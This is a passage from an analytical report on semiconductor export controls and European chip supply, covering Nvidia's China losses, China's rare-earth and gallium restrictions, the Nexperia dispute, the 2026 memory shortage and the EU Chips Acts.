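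Nvidia has lost a lot of business in China. It took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold H20s and related commitments in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Even with licences for the H200, the company expected no revenue from China, according to a Wccftech headline.

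Demand elsewhere has made up for some of the lost sales. Nvidia still reported revenue of $46.7 billion, then a record, in the quarter with the $8 billion loss, and it could use scarce TSMC capacity for other customers' orders. A 2024 CSIS study, also cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found no harm to innovation across thirty companies, but it came out before the H20 ban. Toolmakers have fewer alternatives, because they may not find a buyer in Taiwan for a machine that SMIC cannot buy. In October 2025 Applied Materials estimated that the 50 percent affiliates rule, now suspended, would by itself cost it $600 million in revenue over the following financial year.

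## Retaliation, shortages and Europe's supply of chips

Export controls can also harm buyers they don't target. In autumn 2025, European carmakers nearly ran out of chips that cost a few cents each, after a dispute that arose partly from a US rule aimed at Chinese companies.

The most direct cause of such shortages is retaliation. A government that loses access to advanced chips may restrict something its rival needs, and third countries often need it too. Fear of future controls can also cause shortages, because buyers stockpile. Suppose a factory uses 100 chips a month and decides to hold three months' stock instead of one. If it builds up the stock over a quarter, it orders 500 chips instead of 300, although it uses no more than before. When many factories do this at once, some can't get the chips they order.

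Suppliers may also serve favoured markets first. The US terms for H200 sales to China, for example, require them to give American customers priority. *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), an audit by the European Court of Auditors, reports that companies and national authorities worried about export controls from several sources, including the EU itself. They feared higher production costs, late deliveries of equipment and poorer access to materials.

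### China's controls on materials and technology

China produces 95% of the world's refined gallium, according to the European Court of Auditors. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule on ASML's scanners, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. The requirement took effect on 1 August. Chinese customs recorded exports of 5.15 tonnes of gallium products in July and none in August, because exporters were still waiting for licences. Shipments later resumed.

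In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated a month earlier that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could reduce American output by $3.4 billion, far more than the metals cost. China also had trouble preventing diversion through other countries. Reuters reported that the United States imported more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after the ban.

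China next restricted rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, disk drives and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, in response to new US tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. The requirement applied to every destination, so European companies had to wait for licences too. By early June, the European car parts association CLEPA said that China had approved only about a quarter of the applications and that several European production lines had stopped.

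The rules of October 2025 went much further. They covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, and any made abroad in which Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the value. A scanner worth €200 million would have needed Chinese permission if it contained €200,000 of the listed materials. Chinese officials would have reviewed applications individually if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory with at least 256 layers.

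China suspended the October rules before most of the foreign-goods provisions took effect, but kept the April licence requirements. That suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, and a separate suspension of the metals ban was due to end on 27 November. The two-month extension that China announced in November applied to its controls on 16 US entities. European manufacturers should confirm the status of the other measures before relying on them. Even where an extension applies, two months is too short to be much help to a company planning a factory.

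In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 technologies, including some involving AI models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers installing a restricted model abroad but not using it through a website or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

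The draft changes little for a hospital in Munich that already runs an openly published Chinese model. But a company that wants to run a restricted model on its own servers in Frankfurt could need China's permission to use the model, while its supply of chips would depend on US rules.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker based in Nijmegen, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the US affiliates rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law it had never used.

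The act lets the government intervene in a company to protect the supply of critical goods. Dataconomy's *What did Nexperia do to trigger a highly exceptional Dutch intervention* (2025) reports that the economic affairs ministry cited "acute signals of serious governance shortcomings" and a risk that Nexperia's chips could become unavailable in an emergency, but gave no details of the risk. According to Mishra's *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (2025), for a year Nexperia could not move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make other major strategic decisions without the government's consent.

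In early October the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes, separately suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive. It also gave a court-appointed manager control of nearly all of Nexperia's shares. Court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch ministry in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to win an exemption from the affiliates rule. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure.

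On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its European output to China for packaging, mainly in Dongguan. Finished chips that European customers had ordered were therefore stuck in China. Nexperia told carmakers it could no longer guarantee supplies, Foo reported for Reuters. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada, and the German supplier Bosch cut working hours at some of its plants.

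In November China began to exempt chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. These steps ended the worst of the export shortage, but the company remained divided. Nexperia's Dutch managers had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, saying that the plant had not paid for them, and the Chinese side looked for wafers elsewhere.

The Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation in February 2026 and left its interim measures in place. According to the law firm CMS, the investigation covers conflicts of interest, board decisions, dealings with the Dutch government and disputes with the Chinese affiliates. Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption* quotes the court as seeing signs that Zhang had changed strategy "under threat of upcoming sanctions measures" without consulting other board members. The court also found that the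 split had seriously disrupted production and put deliveries at risk.

Since then the two sides have taken each other to court in both countries. At Wingtech's request, a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, the state newspaper Global Times reported in *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia said that daily operations would continue as normal (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). In November Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese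 investors (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

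The Dutch government acted to keep chips available, but within weeks they were harder to get. The order gave the government power over the board in Nijmegen but not over the packaging plant in Dongguan, and the shortage suggests that it had no good plan for the 70% of European output that went through China. Defenders of the order can reply that Zhang might otherwise have moved production out of Europe for good. The court's findings give that fear some support, though the investigation has yet to settle it.

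### Why a cheap chip can stop a factory

Nexperia's products connect a car's battery to its motors and help to run its lights and brakes. A missing diode that costs five cents could hold up a car that sells for €30,000. The carmaker can't leave the diode out, and before fitting a replacement it has to test whether the part is safe and reliable over the car's lifetime. Other companies make similar parts, but they can't quickly make up for the loss of a large supplier.

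A shortage of AI chips usually has a more gradual effect than a shortage of basic parts. A data centre that receives 1,800 H100s instead of 2,000 has 10% less computing power but can still open. If it lacks a few parts for its power supplies, it may not be able to run the servers at all.

A chip shortage during the pandemic had already pushed German car production down to its 1975 level, according to the European Court of Auditors. The performance limits for AI chips don't cover Nexperia's diodes, and policymakers who build security policy around the most powerful processors can easily overlook them. The Dutch government told other EU ministers in December 2025 that the dispute had exposed weaknesses across many industries (Council of the EU's *Nexperia update and next steps* (2025)).

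### The memory shortage of 2026

The current shortage of computer memory comes instead from AI servers' demand for high-bandwidth memory, which takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. If a factory moves 20% of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory, it loses 20% of its ordinary output and gains only about 7% as many gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory as it originally made of ordinary memory.

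Supply agreements and fixed orders for AI now take up about half of available memory capacity, according to the market research firm IDC. IDC forecasts that average smartphone prices will rise by about 29% this year and that shipments of phones and computers will fall by about 14%, as reported in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

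Export controls probably explain little of this. Restrictions on tools make it harder for Chinese factories to add memory capacity, while the ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China leaves more for everyone else. Chinese companies also bought large stocks before that ban, but that was two years ago, and demand from data centres has grown enormously since then.

The two kinds of scarcity differ in whether a buyer can solve the problem with money. A phone maker in Europe can get memory in 2026 if it pays enough, though that may leave a poorer competitor without it. Huawei can't lawfully buy high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix without a licence, however much it offers. The remedies also differ. China eased the Nexperia shortage within weeks by letting finished chips leave, but making more memory requires new factories, which take years to build.

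### What the European Chips Act can do

The European Chips Act, Regulation 2023/1781, has applied since September 2023. It supports research, makes it easier for governments to subsidise factories, and sets up a system for handling shortages. The announced funding was at least €43 billion, and private investors were expected to contribute about as much again. The Commission controls about 10% of the public money, so national governments largely decide where factories go.

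A government may subsidise a "first-of-a-kind" factory, one whose products or manufacturing methods are new to Europe. By late 2025 the Commission had approved state aid for 11 such projects, with a total investment of more than €32 billion. Four, including TSMC's joint venture in Dresden and Infineon's new plant there, also had a status that speeds up permits. In return, the Commission can require them to prioritise certain orders during a crisis.

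Those powers do not apply automatically. The Commission and the European Semiconductor Board, which represents the member states, watch for signs of disruption. If a shortage threatens critical sectors such as energy, health or digital infrastructure, the Commission can ask the member states, acting through the Council, to activate a crisis stage. The Commission may then:

- require companies to provide information on capacity and disruptions;
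- buy chips on behalf of member states, if at least two ask for this;
- order factories with the special status to give priority to critical customers.

The Council did not activate the crisis stage over Nexperia. Car manufacturing is not on the act's list of critical sectors, although transport is. The Commission could not have used priority orders either, because the factories subject to them will not start operating before 2028. The European Court of Auditors doubts how well the orders will work after that, because a factory needs time to adapt a production line even to a similar chip.

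The power to issue priority orders would be almost useless for AI chips. TSMC's Dresden plant will make chips at 12 nanometres and above, while Nvidia's leading processors, such as the H100, need much finer technology, so the plant could not make them even under a priority order. The power would do little to secure memory either, because no company mass-produces computer memory in the EU.

### The 20% target

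The EU wants to produce 20% of the world's chips by value by 2030. Its share was 9.8% in 2022, as Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025) reports, and a forecast for the Commission put it at 11.7% in 2030. The European Court of Auditors said the EU was very unlikely to meet the target.

The auditors expected annual chip revenue to grow from $600 billion in 2022 to $1 trillion in 2030. On those figures, European sales would have to rise from about $59 billion to $117 billion just to reach an 11.7% share, and to $200 billion to reach 20%. These sums are rough because the official share also counts equipment and design. *EU Chips Act “needs a reality check,” say auditors* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Annemie Turtelboom, who led the audit, said Europe would need to roughly quadruple its production capacity.

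ASML estimated in 2022 that reaching 20% would take €251 billion of investment, about three times the €86 billion the act was meant to raise. ASML would gain from more spending on chip factories, but the progress of individual projects also suggests that Europe will miss the target. Of the 13 actual or possible first-of-a-kind factories the auditors counted, only two would have made the most advanced chips, and the chipmaker behind them had put both on hold.

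The AI boom has since made the target look even less realistic. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) cites a forecast that the world chip market will grow by 90% this year to $1.51 trillion, mainly because of AI and memory. If Europe started the year with 10% of the market and its sales grew by 20%, its share would still fall to 6.3%.

A share of world revenue is a poor measure of secure supply. Europe could raise its share by making more expensive chips and still run out of five-cent diodes. The act's preamble says that Europe needs both advanced and older chips. But the Commission wrote the act in a hurry and without a full impact assessment, so the auditors found it hard to judge whether it gives enough weight to the ordinary chips that industry uses.

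### The second Chips Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Chips Act. Its proposal, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), puts more emphasis on creating demand for European chips, for example by letting public buyers consider security of supply as well as price when they buy equipment for essential services. It would also give the highest priority to a factory for advanced chips, including AI chips. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033, so Europe would have to import nearly all such chips for years even if the project stayed on schedule.

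To prepare for shortages, the Commission wants companies to share information through a common platform. Members would exchange aggregated data that is not commercially sensitive, and would be exempt from the Commission's own requests for information. This exemption could weaken the system, because in a crisis like Nexperia's, officials need to know how many weeks of stock each brake manufacturer has left, and a company might consider that sensitive.

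A plan for managing chip crises is due by mid-2027. A leaked draft of the law had also retained joint purchasing and priority orders placed with subsidised factories, according to Euronews (2026). Ministers debated the proposal on 24 September (Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026)). On 2 December, the European Committee of the Regions adopted an opinion calling for faster procedures and less paperwork (European Committee of the Regions' *Chips Act 2.0*). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, so the 2023 act remains in force.

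### Europe's dependence on American permission

The Commission acknowledges that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips. Because of this dependence, US export rules can divide the single market. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put member states in different tiers, so a cloud company could have bought chips more easily for a data centre in Germany than for one in Poland.

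That rule is gone, and sales to EU countries generally need no US licence. But the US government can change this, and European buyers have no enforceable right to licence-free sales. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the licence requirement, and BIS can restrict a particular chip by letter, as it did with the H20.

Europe's closest thing to an assurance is a joint statement on trade from August 2025. The EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, enough for about a million Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each, and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. In return, the United States said it would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place. It did not promise a quantity or delivery date, or rule out new restrictions.

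Europe could threaten to retaliate if Washington cut off its supply of chips. The threat might deter Washington, since every leading chip factory outside China needs ASML's machines. EU law allows export restrictions in response to economic coercion. But carrying out the threat would make Europe's shortage worse. If ASML stopped supplying spare parts to TSMC, it would slow production of the processors that European data centres want to buy.

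A data-centre operator can partly protect itself by keeping spares. For a cluster of 2,000 H100s, a 5% reserve is 100 chips, or about $3 million at $30,000 each. The spares would cover ordinary failures for a while if deliveries stopped, but the operator could not expand or move to newer chips.
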